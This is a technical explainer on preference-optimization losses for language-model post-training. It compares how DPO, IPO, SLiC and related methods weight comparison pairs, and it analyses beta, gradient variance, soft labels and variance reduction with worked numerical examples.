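The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same general coefficient, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, use it to treat three well-known methods as one family. Each method borrows a loss from binary classification, where the task is to predict which response won. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO (identity preference optimization) the squared loss $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$. The table shows $-f'(m)$ for each, leaving out the common factor $\beta$:

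| Margin $m$ | Logistic (DPO), $\sigma(-m)$ | Squared (IPO), $2(1-m)$ | Hinge (SLiC), 1 if $m<1$, else 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 10 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −6 | 0 |

A negative margin means that the trained policy has shifted, relative to the reference policy, towards the response people liked less. The useful comparison is within a column, because changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor between columns. A pair at $m=-4$ counts about twice as much as a pair at $m=0$ under the logistic loss and five times as much under the squared loss. Under the hinge loss, the two pairs count equally.

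Every pair starts at $m=0$, so DPO initially gives each one a weight of one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out.

The losses differ most at large positive margins. The squared loss moves the margin toward $m=1$ and reduces it if it goes higher, while the hinge loss has no effect past that point. The logistic weight used in DPO shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so DPO keeps increasing the margin if one response is always preferred. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that chooses among three responses, trained on labels that always rank them in the same order. The logistic loss keeps raising the probability of the top response, while the squared and hinge losses hold the policy closer to its uniform starting point.

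Published versions of these losses use different conventions. The original IPO loss, given in *Preference as Reward* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024), squares the difference between $\Delta$ and a target of $1/(2\tau)$. With $\beta = 2\tau$, it equals the squared loss above divided by $\beta^2$, so it has the same minimum but a different gradient scale. The original SLiC loss, as presented in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), has no reference policy and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a good response. The gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show that only this term remains once a pair has met its margin. The table uses the later form of SLiC from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which measures the margin relative to the reference policy.

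### The two roles of beta

In DPO, $\beta$ appears twice in the multiplier on the contrast direction, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The $\beta$ in front scales the whole update, and the $\beta$ inside the logistic function determines how far the policy must move before the weight shrinks.

Take a pair with a log-ratio difference of 20. Relative to the reference, the odds of the preferred response over the other have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. That sounds extreme, but log-probabilities add up over tokens. Two responses of 100 tokens reach it if each token of the preferred one becomes 10% more likely and each token of the other 10% less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2, the logistic weight is 0.119, and the multiplier is 0.0119, about a quarter of its starting value of 0.05. Other values of $\beta$ give a very different picture:

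| $\beta$ | Multiplier at $\Delta=0$ | Margin at $\Delta=20$ | Multiplier at $\Delta=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0045 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.0119 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.00002 |

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and $\beta = 0.5$ for summarisation. At 0.5, the pair starts with the strongest push of the three values of $\beta$, but almost none is left by $\Delta = 20$. The push at 0.01 is weak to begin with, and 90% of it remains at $\Delta = 20$.

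Because $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty in DPO's derivation, one would expect a smaller $\beta$ to let the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that with a fixed learning rate this holds only down to a point. Suppose training on a pair effectively stops once the multiplier drops below some tolerance $t$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = t$ and solving gives

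$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{t} - 1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2t$, the multiplier starts below the tolerance and the policy hardly moves. The distance it moves peaks at about $\beta = 4.6t$ and declines as $\beta$ increases further.

Kruzhilov tested this on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. At the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token for $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 for $\beta = 0.01$, and at the smallest values the policy stayed close to the reference. The tolerance is a fitted number that combines gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the length of training, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts where the peak will fall.

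These differences may not appear in the loss, because it depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. Kruzhilov compared a run at $\beta = 0.01$ with one at $\beta = 0.02$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed about threefold, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

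The choice of $\beta$ can also matter more than the choice of loss. Near $m=0$, the logistic weight is approximately $\tfrac12(1 - m/2)$ and the squared-loss weight is $2(1-m)$. Apart from overall scale, DPO with twice the $\beta$ therefore behaves much like IPO early in training. Tang and colleagues trained summarisation policies with six losses over a range of $\beta$ values and scored them with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model. All six losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences. The squared loss and its truncated version did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. The experiment covered only one task, and the losses may compare differently when labels are much noisier.

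### Overall scale and pattern

Multiplying every pair weight by a constant $c$ multiplies the estimated update by $c$. Its mean grows by a factor of $c$ and its variance by $c^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change:

$$\frac{\lVert c\,g \rVert}{\sqrt{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}}$$

Making every weight ten times smaller lowers the gradient variance by a factor of a hundred but does not make the update more reliable. To do that, a method has to change the relative sizes of the weights. Changing them can also change the direction of the expected update, and it affects the effective sample size of the batch.

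At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so halving $\beta$ only changes the scale of the gradient. Later, when the pairs have different margins, it also changes their relative weights, because the logistic function gives them more similar weights when $\beta$ is small.

What a change of scale does in practice depends on the optimizer. With plain SGD, multiplying the weights by $c$ is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average of each coordinate's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second:

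$$\text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\nu} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ are the two averages, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling every gradient by $c$ scales both $\hat\mu$ and $\sqrt{\hat\nu}$ by $c$, so $c$ cancels unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that $c$ cancels almost completely for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. In runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the policy barely changed at $\beta = 10^{-6}$ but clearly learned at $10^{-3}$.

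If all the margins in a dataset grow slowly together, all of DPO's weights shrink together, and Adam scales the shrinking gradients back up. The shrinking weights therefore protect the policy less than the formula suggests. Adam still preserves the relative weights of the pairs, so a pair that the policy has learned keeps a smaller share of the update than one it has not learned. RMSprop, the optimizer in the original DPO experiments, normalises gradients in much the same way.

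Gradient-norm clipping acts on the whole batch. If the batch's gradient is longer than a threshold, clipping shortens it to the threshold and keeps its direction. Suppose the threshold is 1 and two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 4. Clipping leaves the first at 0.5 and shortens the second to 1, so the second batch counts twice as much as the first. If all weights were ten times larger, both gradients would be clipped to length 1 and the batches would count equally. If all weights were ten times smaller, the lengths would be 0.05 and 0.4, neither would be clipped, and the second batch would count eight times as much. Clipping preserves the relative weights of pairs within a batch, but it makes the relative weights of batches depend on the overall scale, so the signal-to-noise ratio is no longer exactly independent of $c$.

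### The DPO paper's unweighted ablation

Rafailov and colleagues label the logistic factor "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong" and argue that it is important, because a version without it can make the language model degenerate. That version, which they call unlikelihood training, raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ with a constant weight. Their evidence is an appendix table with two sample summaries of Reddit posts, in which the model breaks down and repeats the word "when". They report no scores for this version on summarisation or dialogue, because they dropped it from both after finding its output generally meaningless. They kept it for a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, where they also tried a smaller weight on the term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response.

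The samples show that a constant weight can destroy a model, but not that the logistic curve prevents this, because removing the weight also removes the stopping point and the reference policy's influence on the gradient. The unweighted loss is $-m$, which has no minimum, so the policy can always lower it by making the dispreferred response less likely. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to this unconstrained minimisation. The reference policy enters DPO's gradient only through $m$, so with a constant weight the gradient doesn't depend on it. Only the starting point then ties the trained model to the reference policy.

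The hinge loss also gives each pair a constant weight until the margin reaches 1, when the weight drops to zero. Tang and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the logistic loss in summarisation, which suggests that reducing the weight at some point matters more than the exact curve it follows.

A constant weight does not always lead to collapse. Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by $\beta$, which removes the factor in front and leaves a weight of $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches one half for every pair, which gives the unweighted update. The run at $\beta = 0$ was less stable than any run with a positive $\beta$, but it trained, and it was among the best at separating held-out pairs. Wide gaps between responses improve that measure whether or not the model still writes sensible text. The first steps of DPO and the unweighted version differ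 only in scale, so the damage probably depends on how long and how fast the model is trained.

### Wrong labels and right ones

The logistic weight is largest on pairs that the policy orders against the label. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as focusing optimization on correcting errors, and it works as intended when the label is right. But if a labeler clicks the wrong button, the policy's margin on that pair falls as it learns from similar pairs with correct labels. If the margin reaches −4, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.982, close to the maximum, while a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 4 gets 0.018. The mislabelled pair then has about 55 times the weight of the correct one, and the margin alone is not enough to determine whether the policy or the labeler made the mistake.

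In one respect, the Bradley-Terry model should behave this way. If all these pairs shared one contrast direction, one wrong label for every 55 right ones would hold the margin at 4, where the policy's implied preference matches the share of labels that are right. But each real pair has its own contrast direction, and a large network can memorize an individual wrong label.

Switching to another convex loss would not help. For a convex loss, $-f'(m)$ never decreases as $m$ falls, so the pairs that the policy orders most strongly against their labels always get at least as much weight as the rest. The table compares DPO with three alternatives, again without the factor $\beta$:

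| Loss | $m=-4$ | $m=0$ | $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| cDPO, assuming 10% wrong labels | 0.882 | 0.4 | −0.082 |
| Savage loss | 0.035 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| MPO | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. It stops widening the margin at about 2.2 and reduces larger margins, but a mislabelled pair keeps most of its weight. The Savage loss, $\sigma(-m)^2$, comes from work on classifiers that resist outliers. Tang and colleagues include it in their family of convex losses, but it is not convex, which is why its weight can shrink at both large positive and large negative margins.

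In MPO (maximum preference optimization), which Jiang and colleagues propose, the weight on a pair also approaches zero when either response is much more probable than the other. MPO replaces $m$ with the plain difference in log-probability between the two responses, with no reference policy. Two ordinary responses can easily differ by 20 before training begins, which gives a weight of about two billionths. The pair then has almost no effect, whether its label is right or wrong.

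Because these losses reduce the weight at both extremes, they also give little weight to correctly labelled pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each label is, and reduces the coefficient to zero or reverses its sign when the label looks flipped.

### Which named objectives differ

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, a procedure for deciding whether two preference objectives are equivalent. Opal describes each method as a series of operations on a margin between two responses. A method can add a term for each response, multiply the margin by a weight, or pass it through a function such as the logistic loss. If the added terms are differences of scores, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function is monotone, the operations reduce to a standard form,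 and methods with the same form count as equivalent. If a method breaks any of these conditions, Opal produces a counterexample.

Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods:

| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO (10) | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Another standard form (15, in 13 forms) | IPO and IPO-MD share one, SimPO and ORPO another; SLiC has its own, as do ten more |
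| Weight depends on the pair or group (5) | GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Outside the framework (3) | PPO, ReMax, RTO |

The counterexample for GRPO uses two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. When they are the only responses in the group, their advantages differ by 2. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 increases the spread of rewards, and the difference drops to about 0.9. GRPO's weight on a pair therefore depends on which other responses are in the group.

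RLOO is in the same row of the table, but the argument does not apply to it. Its update is an average of pairwise terms, each with a coefficient of half the pair's reward gap, and the other responses in the group do not affect that coefficient. The difference between two RLOO advantages is $G/(G-1)$ times the reward gap, so it varies with the size of the group but not with the other rewards in it.

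Methods that are equivalent in Opal's sense agree on which response in every pair is better. Gaikwad notes that they can still have gradients of different sizes and converge to different parameters. DPO and cDPO are equivalent in this sense, but at a margin of 4, DPO still pushes weakly towards the preferred response, while cDPO with a 10% error rate pushes against it. If 90% of labels favour one response, DPO's optimum is a margin of 2.2 and cDPO's is 1.5. Both rank that response first but give it different probabilities, so Gaikwad's statement that equivalent methods have the same optimal policy is too strong for DPO and cDPO.

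Opal uses "weight" more narrowly, to mean a multiplier on the margin inside the loss. Under this definition, DPO passes the test of equal weights for all pairs at a prompt, even though its gradient can weight one of those pairs 50 times as heavily as another. Opal also distinguishes DPO from IPO, although their updates on the first batch of training point in exactly the same direction and Adam removes nearly all of the difference in length.

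## Where the variance in a batch of pairs comes from

Multiplying every pair weight by the same constant doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, so making an update more reliable requires reducing its noise relative to its mean. In a batch of comparison pairs, the noise comes from the choice of prompts, the responses the policy generates and, in DPO, the randomness in each label. Collecting more data to reduce noise from one source may not reduce noise from the others.

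### Prompts, responses and labels

The law of total variance separates these sources. Suppose pupils from many schools take the same test. The variance of all their scores equals the variance of the schools' average scores plus the average variance within a school. Gradients split the same way. Let $h$ be one pair's contribution to the update. Grouping contributions by prompt $x$, and then by the pair of responses, gives

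$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid x]\big)}_{V_{\text{prompt}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h \mid x, y_1, y_2] \mid x)\big]}_{V_{\text{response}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid x, y_1, y_2)\big]}_{V_{\text{label}}}$$

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much the average gradient differs from one prompt to another. A coding question and a request for a poem push the parameters in different directions, and sampling more responses to each doesn't remove that difference. $V_{\text{response}}$ measures how much the gradient depends on which two responses the policy sampled, and $V_{\text{label}}$ is the variance that remains once the prompt and both responses are fixed.

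If a batch has $n$ prompts, $K$ independent pairs per prompt and $L$ independent labels per pair, the average over all of them has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{response}}}{nK} + \frac{V_{\text{label}}}{nKL}$$

More prompts reduce all three parts. More responses per prompt reduce the response and label parts, and more or better labels reduce only the label part. As an illustration, let the three variances be 1, 4 and 3, and start with 64 prompts, one pair per prompt and one label per pair:

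| Batch | Variance |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.125 |
| Twice as many prompts | 0.063 |
| Two pairs per prompt | 0.070 |
| Two labels per pair | 0.102 |
| Exact preference probabilities in place of labels | 0.078 |

Even with unlimited responses to the same 64 prompts, the variance would still be 0.016. The formula assumes that pairs are independent, so it overstates the benefit of forming many overlapping pairs from one group.

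When the reward model is frozen, randomness in the labels adds no variance to the policy gradient, because the model always gives the same two responses the same reward gap. That randomness affected the reward model when developers fitted it, and it remains as fixed errors in the rewards.

### More prompts or more responses

Each response costs computing time, so the practical question is how to spend a fixed number of them. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, analyse a batch of $B$ responses with $G$ responses to each of $B/G$ prompts. If every prompt has a fixed baseline, then

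$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{V_{\text{within}} + G\,V_{\text{prompt}}}{B}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of a single response's contribution, given its prompt. The variance grows with $G$, so the best use of the budget is one response to each of $B$ prompts.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model with right-or-wrong rewards. They compared one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of responses constant, and used a pass rate recorded in advance as each prompt's baseline. Eight responses per prompt gave higher variance at every training step, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. They estimated the variance from Adam's running averages, which blend several steps, so comparing the two arrangements is more informative than either estimate alone.

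Few training runs have a reliable baseline for every prompt in advance. When the baseline comes from the other responses in the group, one response per prompt is impossible and small groups have noisy baselines. Adding the between-prompt part to the leave-one-out variance formula of Gong and colleagues gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\left(G\,V_{\text{prompt}} + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

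with $c_2$ and $c_3$ now averaged over prompts. The minimum is at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/V_{\text{prompt}}}$. If the baseline-noise constant $c_3$ is nine times $V_{\text{prompt}}$, groups of four are best. A more varied set of prompts raises $V_{\text{prompt}}$ and favours smaller groups.

Prompts can also receive different numbers of responses. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins and gives each bin its own number of responses, $n_b$. The variance for a prompt in bin $b$ is at most $v_b/n_b$, where $v_b$ is a constant for the bin. The bound holds even for GRPO, whose advantages depend on the whole group, provided that changing one response changes the estimate only slightly. Minimising the sum of these bounds for a fixed budget makes $n_b$ proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, so a bin with four times the variance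 should get twice as many responses. Survey statisticians use the same rule, and *Variance Reduction Methods*, a course text on simulation, traces the theory to Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934.

### The noise in one label

The label part has an exact formula in DPO. With $p$ and $q$ again the true and implied probabilities that $y_1$ wins, a single label gives a coefficient of $\beta(1-q)$ with probability $p$ and $-\beta q$ otherwise, with a mean of $\beta(p-q)$. Subtracting the squared mean from the mean square gives the variance:

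$$\beta^2\big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 - (p-q)^2\big] = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

The variance of the coefficient does not depend on the policy's own $q$, because the coefficient's two possible values are always $\beta$ apart. Multiplying this variance by the squared length of the contrast direction gives the pair's contribution to $V_{\text{label}}$.

At the start of training $q$ is one half, so every label produces a coefficient of $+\beta/2$ or $-\beta/2$. All pairs therefore push equally hard along their contrast directions, but the share of the push that carries information depends on the reward gap. Leaving out $\beta^2$:

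| Reward gap | $p$ | Signal, $(p-0.5)^2$ | Noise, $p(1-p)$ | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0006 | 0.249 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.197 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.205 | 0.045 | 0.2 |

Signal and noise always add up to 0.25. For a pair with a gap of 0.1, developers would have to average about 400 labels to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. As training moves $q$ toward $p$, the signal shrinks to zero while the noise stays the same.

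### Soft labels

A soft label removes this noise by putting the probability $p$ in the loss instead of a recorded choice. With $m$ as the implicit margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The coefficient is then always $\beta(p-q)$, so the expected update is unchanged and the label part of the variance is zero. Conservative DPO has the same form but assumes the same probability for every pair. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, earlier methods with a separate reward model calculate $p$ for each pair as the logistic function of its reward gap.

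In classification, the same substitution is called knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. In *A statistical perspective on distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) find that a teacher with the true class probabilities lowers the variance of the student's objective. A teacher with approximate probabilities also introduces bias, so they judge a teacher by the quality of its probability estimates. In RLHF, the reward model is the teacher. It can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor teacher, for example if it gives a probability of 0.99 where people agree only 73% of the time.

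*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the trade-off to preference data. Its proof that soft labels reduce variance assumes that the teacher's labels are correct on average. If the reward model's probability is instead $p + e$, where $e$ is its error, the coefficient becomes $\beta(p + e - q)$, and training pulls the policy towards $q = p + e$ rather than $q = p$.

For a single pair with a reward gap of 1, the label has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.197} \approx 0.44$, so the reward model's probability is typically more accurate than the label unless it is off by more than 0.44. Averaging over similar pairs reduces label noise but not an error that the pairs share. Over 100 such pairs, the standard deviation of the average label falls to 0.044, so a reward model that overstates the probability by 0.05 whenever the longer answer is better would add more error than the noisy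 labels it replaced.

Reward models also tend to be overconfident about pairs from their own training set. A network that has memorised the recorded choices gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, so its soft labels reproduce the noise in those choices. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reviews earlier work that uses cross-fitting to counter this overfitting and adds a correction to the loss for the bias of the teacher, which here is the reward model. In cross-fitting, developers train the teacher on one part of the data and use it to produce soft labels for another.

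### Pair weights and contrast directions

One can also divide the variance of DPO's update between the weights and the directions. Leaving out $\beta$, a pair contributes $w u$, where $w = \sigma(-m)$ is the logistic weight and $u = s_w - s_l$ is the contrast direction. If $w$ and $u$ are independent, the expectations factor:

$$\mathrm{Var}(wu) = \mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[u]\rVert^2$$

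Replacing $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ with $\mathbb{E}[w]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w)$ and collecting terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(wu) = \mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$$

The $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ term would remain if every pair had the same weight, and the $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ term is the extra noise from unequal weights. At the first step of DPO, every weight is one half, so the formula holds exactly and the variance is $\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(u)$.

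After that, $w$ and $u$ are no longer independent, because both depend on the same two responses and policy. A gradient step on one pair with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta\beta w u$, which raises that pair's log-ratio difference by about $\eta\beta w\lVert u\rVert^2$. Pairs with larger $\lVert u\rVert$ therefore gain margin faster and lose weight sooner. Pairs whose $u$ points the same way as most of the data also gain margin from other pairs' updates, so the pairs that keep high weights tend to have $u$ in other directions.

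A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Let half the pairs have $w = 0.1$ and $u = 4$, and let the other half have $w = 0.4$ and $u = 1$. Every pair contributes $wu = 0.4$, so the variance is zero, but the formula gives 0.33. If the pairs with $u = 4$ had $w = 0.4$ and those with $u = 1$ had $w = 0.1$, the true variance would be 0.56, and the formula would still give 0.33.

### Difficult prompts and close pairs

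In *2D-Curri-DPO*, Li and Zhang (2025) sort training pairs by two kinds of difficulty, prompt complexity and pair distinguishability. To measure a prompt's complexity, they generate ten responses with the reference policy, score how predictable each one is to an outside language model, and take the standard deviation of those scores. A pair's distinguishability is the gap between a judge's scores for its two responses. They divide the pairs into a three-by-three grid by these two measures and train on one cell at a time, usually from easy to hard.

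The KDD 2026 version of the work, on "dual difficulty", justifies the grid with the split between weights and directions. In its account, complex prompts raise the variance of $u$, and pairs that are hard to tell apart raise the variance of $w$. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, the measured gradient variance rises by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 along one axis of the grid and 1.7 to 2.0 along the other. The most extreme cell has 5.4 times the variance of the cell in the opposite corner. This figure is the product of a step along each axis ($2.7 \times 2.0$, or $3.2 \times 1.7$), so it is not separate evidence.

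These numbers support the theory only if the variance table's distinguishability columns are difficulty ranks, which run from 1 for the clearest pairs to 3 for the closest. The paper also uses the term for raw scores, where a higher score means a clearer preference, and the table does not specify which it uses. If the columns are raw scores, variance rises as the preference becomes clearer, which contradicts the theory's prediction that it rises as pairs become harder to tell apart.

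Ranks seem more likely. The paper also tabulates the number of samples in each cell, and its commentary on that table places complex prompts with low distinguishability at the bottom right, so those columns must run from easily distinguished pairs to close ones. The other reading is still possible, because two responses of very different quality may have a longer contrast direction between them.

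Even with ranks, the measurements would not show that unequal weights cause the extra variance. DPO's weight for a pair depends on the policy's own margin, not on the judge's scores, and all pairs have equal weight when training begins. Close pairs also have less predictable labels, which add noise whatever the weights are.

The paper's derivation treats $w$ and $u$ as nearly independent because prompt complexity and distinguishability have a correlation of only 0.12 on UltraFeedback. That does not follow, since a pair's weight can still depend on its contrast direction within a single cell. The paper's estimate that the neglected covariance terms made up less than 8% of the variance in its experiments is better support. In the proof, the paper also adds a third term that the other two already include, then drops it and calls the result a lower bound, although the two-term split is an equality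 under independence.

With the two-dimensional ordering, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 8.48 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, compared with 8.15 for standard DPO and 8.28 for ordering by distinguishability alone. Assigning pairs to stages at random gave 8.08, so the gain came from the order and not from training in stages. The gain is harder to attribute to lower variance, because a stage that uses only one cell has a different expected gradient from the whole dataset, and starting with easy examples may help for other reasons.

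### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a batch behave like a smaller one. Suppose each of $N$ pairs carries independent noise of variance $v$, and the update is the weighted average $\sum w_i u_i / \sum w_i$. Its variance is $v \sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An equally weighted average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ pairs would have variance $v/N_{\text{eff}}$, so the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

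It equals $N$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single pair has all the weight. Rescaling the weights does not change it.

Five pairs with implicit margins of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 have DPO weights of 0.982, 0.881, 0.5, 0.119 and 0.018. The weights sum to 2.5 and their squares to about 2.005, so

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2.5^2}{2.005} \approx 3.1$$

The batch is about as noisy as 3.1 equally weighted pairs. If $\beta$ were halved and the policy stayed the same, the margins would halve and the effective sample size would rise from 3.1 to 3.8.

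Effective sample size is closely related to the split above. One can rewrite it as

$$\frac{N}{N_{\text{eff}}} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}$$

with the mean and variance taken over the batch. When individual contrast directions are much longer than their average, $\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2$ is close to $\mathrm{Var}(u)$. Unequal weights then multiply the variance, relative to the squared average weight, by $N/N_{\text{eff}}$, which is 1.6 for the five pairs.

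The calculation assumes equally noisy pairs. In the one-dimensional example, two pairs with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 have an effective sample size of about 1.5, although both contribute the same amount to the update. A small effective sample size can be desirable. If half the pairs have very unreliable labels, giving them little weight lowers both the effective sample size and the variance.

### Shared and antithetic noise

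An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can compute a response's log-probability exactly. A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds, and computing the exact log-probability is impractical. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train such a model with DPO using estimated log-probabilities. For each estimate, they choose a random masking level, hide that share of the response's tokens, and measure how well the model predicts them. The average over all possible masks is a lower bound on the log-probability, and they treat this bound as a close approximation.

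The implicit margin combines four of these estimates, one from the policy and one from the reference for each response. Noise in the margin adds a fourth part to the variance. It also biases the logistic weight, because the weight is a curved function of the margin. For example, a true margin of 2 gives a weight of 0.119, but if the estimated margin is −2 or 6 with equal probability, the average weight is 0.44, nearly four times the correct value.

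Zhu and colleagues reduce this noise by using the same masked copies of a response for the policy and the reference. If $a$ and $b$ are the two estimates, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

Suppose the policy term and the reference term each have a variance of 100. Their difference has a variance of 200 if the masks are independent, but only 4 if the masks are shared and the terms have a correlation of 0.98. At the first step of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so shared masks cancel the noise completely.

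*LLaDA 1.5* calls this antithetic sampling, but the usual name is common random numbers. As *Variance Reduction Methods* explains, antithetic variates cancel noise through negative dependence, while common random numbers use the same random draws on both sides of a comparison. For example, an antithetic estimate of the mean of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 pairs each draw $z$ with $1-z$, so their errors cancel and each pair averages exactly 0.5. Negative correlation reduces the variance of a sum, but reducing the variance of a difference, such as policy minus reference, requires positive correlation.

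An ablation with an eight-billion-parameter model shows what each choice contributes. The gradient column contains only the variance due to estimating log-probabilities, and GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics:

| Masked copies per response | Shared with reference | Variance of margin | Variance of gradient | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 |
| 4, all at one masking level | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 |
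| 4, at separate levels | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 |
| 4, at separate levels | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 |
| 8, at separate levels | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 |

Masks drawn at the same level share the noise from the choice of that level, so using separate masking levels reduces variance more than drawing several masks at one level. New prompts reduce variance more than extra responses to old prompts for the same reason.

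Sharing masks between the policy and the reference cuts the variance of the margin about a thousandfold, but that of the gradient only fourfold. The reference is frozen, so its noise can affect the gradient only through the pair weight, which stays between 0 and 1 however wrong the margin is. The policy's contrast direction is estimated from a few masks, and sharing them with the reference does not make that estimate more accurate.

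The benchmark scores follow gradient variance more closely than margin variance. The run with four unshared masks scored higher than the run with a single shared mask on eight of nine benchmarks. Its margin variance was 50 times as large, but its gradient variance was slightly lower. Gradient variance does not explain the results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where the unshared run scored 15.6, ahead of even the run with eight shared masks at 14.3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent masks may help on some tasks by exposing the model to more varied data.

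## Weighting pairs by reward gap, confidence or noise

A loss such as DPO's sets each pair's weight from the label and the policy's margin alone. Developers often know more about a pair, such as how far apart its rewards are or how reliable its label is. Several methods multiply the pair's loss by a further weight $a$ that reflects this, so the step on one pair becomes

$$a\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_w - s_l)$$

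A constant $a$ would only rescale the update, so the important questions are how $a$ varies between pairs and whether that variation changes the final policy or only the path training takes to it.

### When an added weight moves the optimum

Suppose $y_1$ wins with probability $p$, and the pair gets weight $a_1$ if the label favours $y_1$ and $a_2$ if it favours $y_2$. The expected coefficient on the contrast direction is $\beta\,[\,p\,a_1(1-q) - (1-p)\,a_2\,q\,]$, which is zero when

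$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a_1}{a_2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

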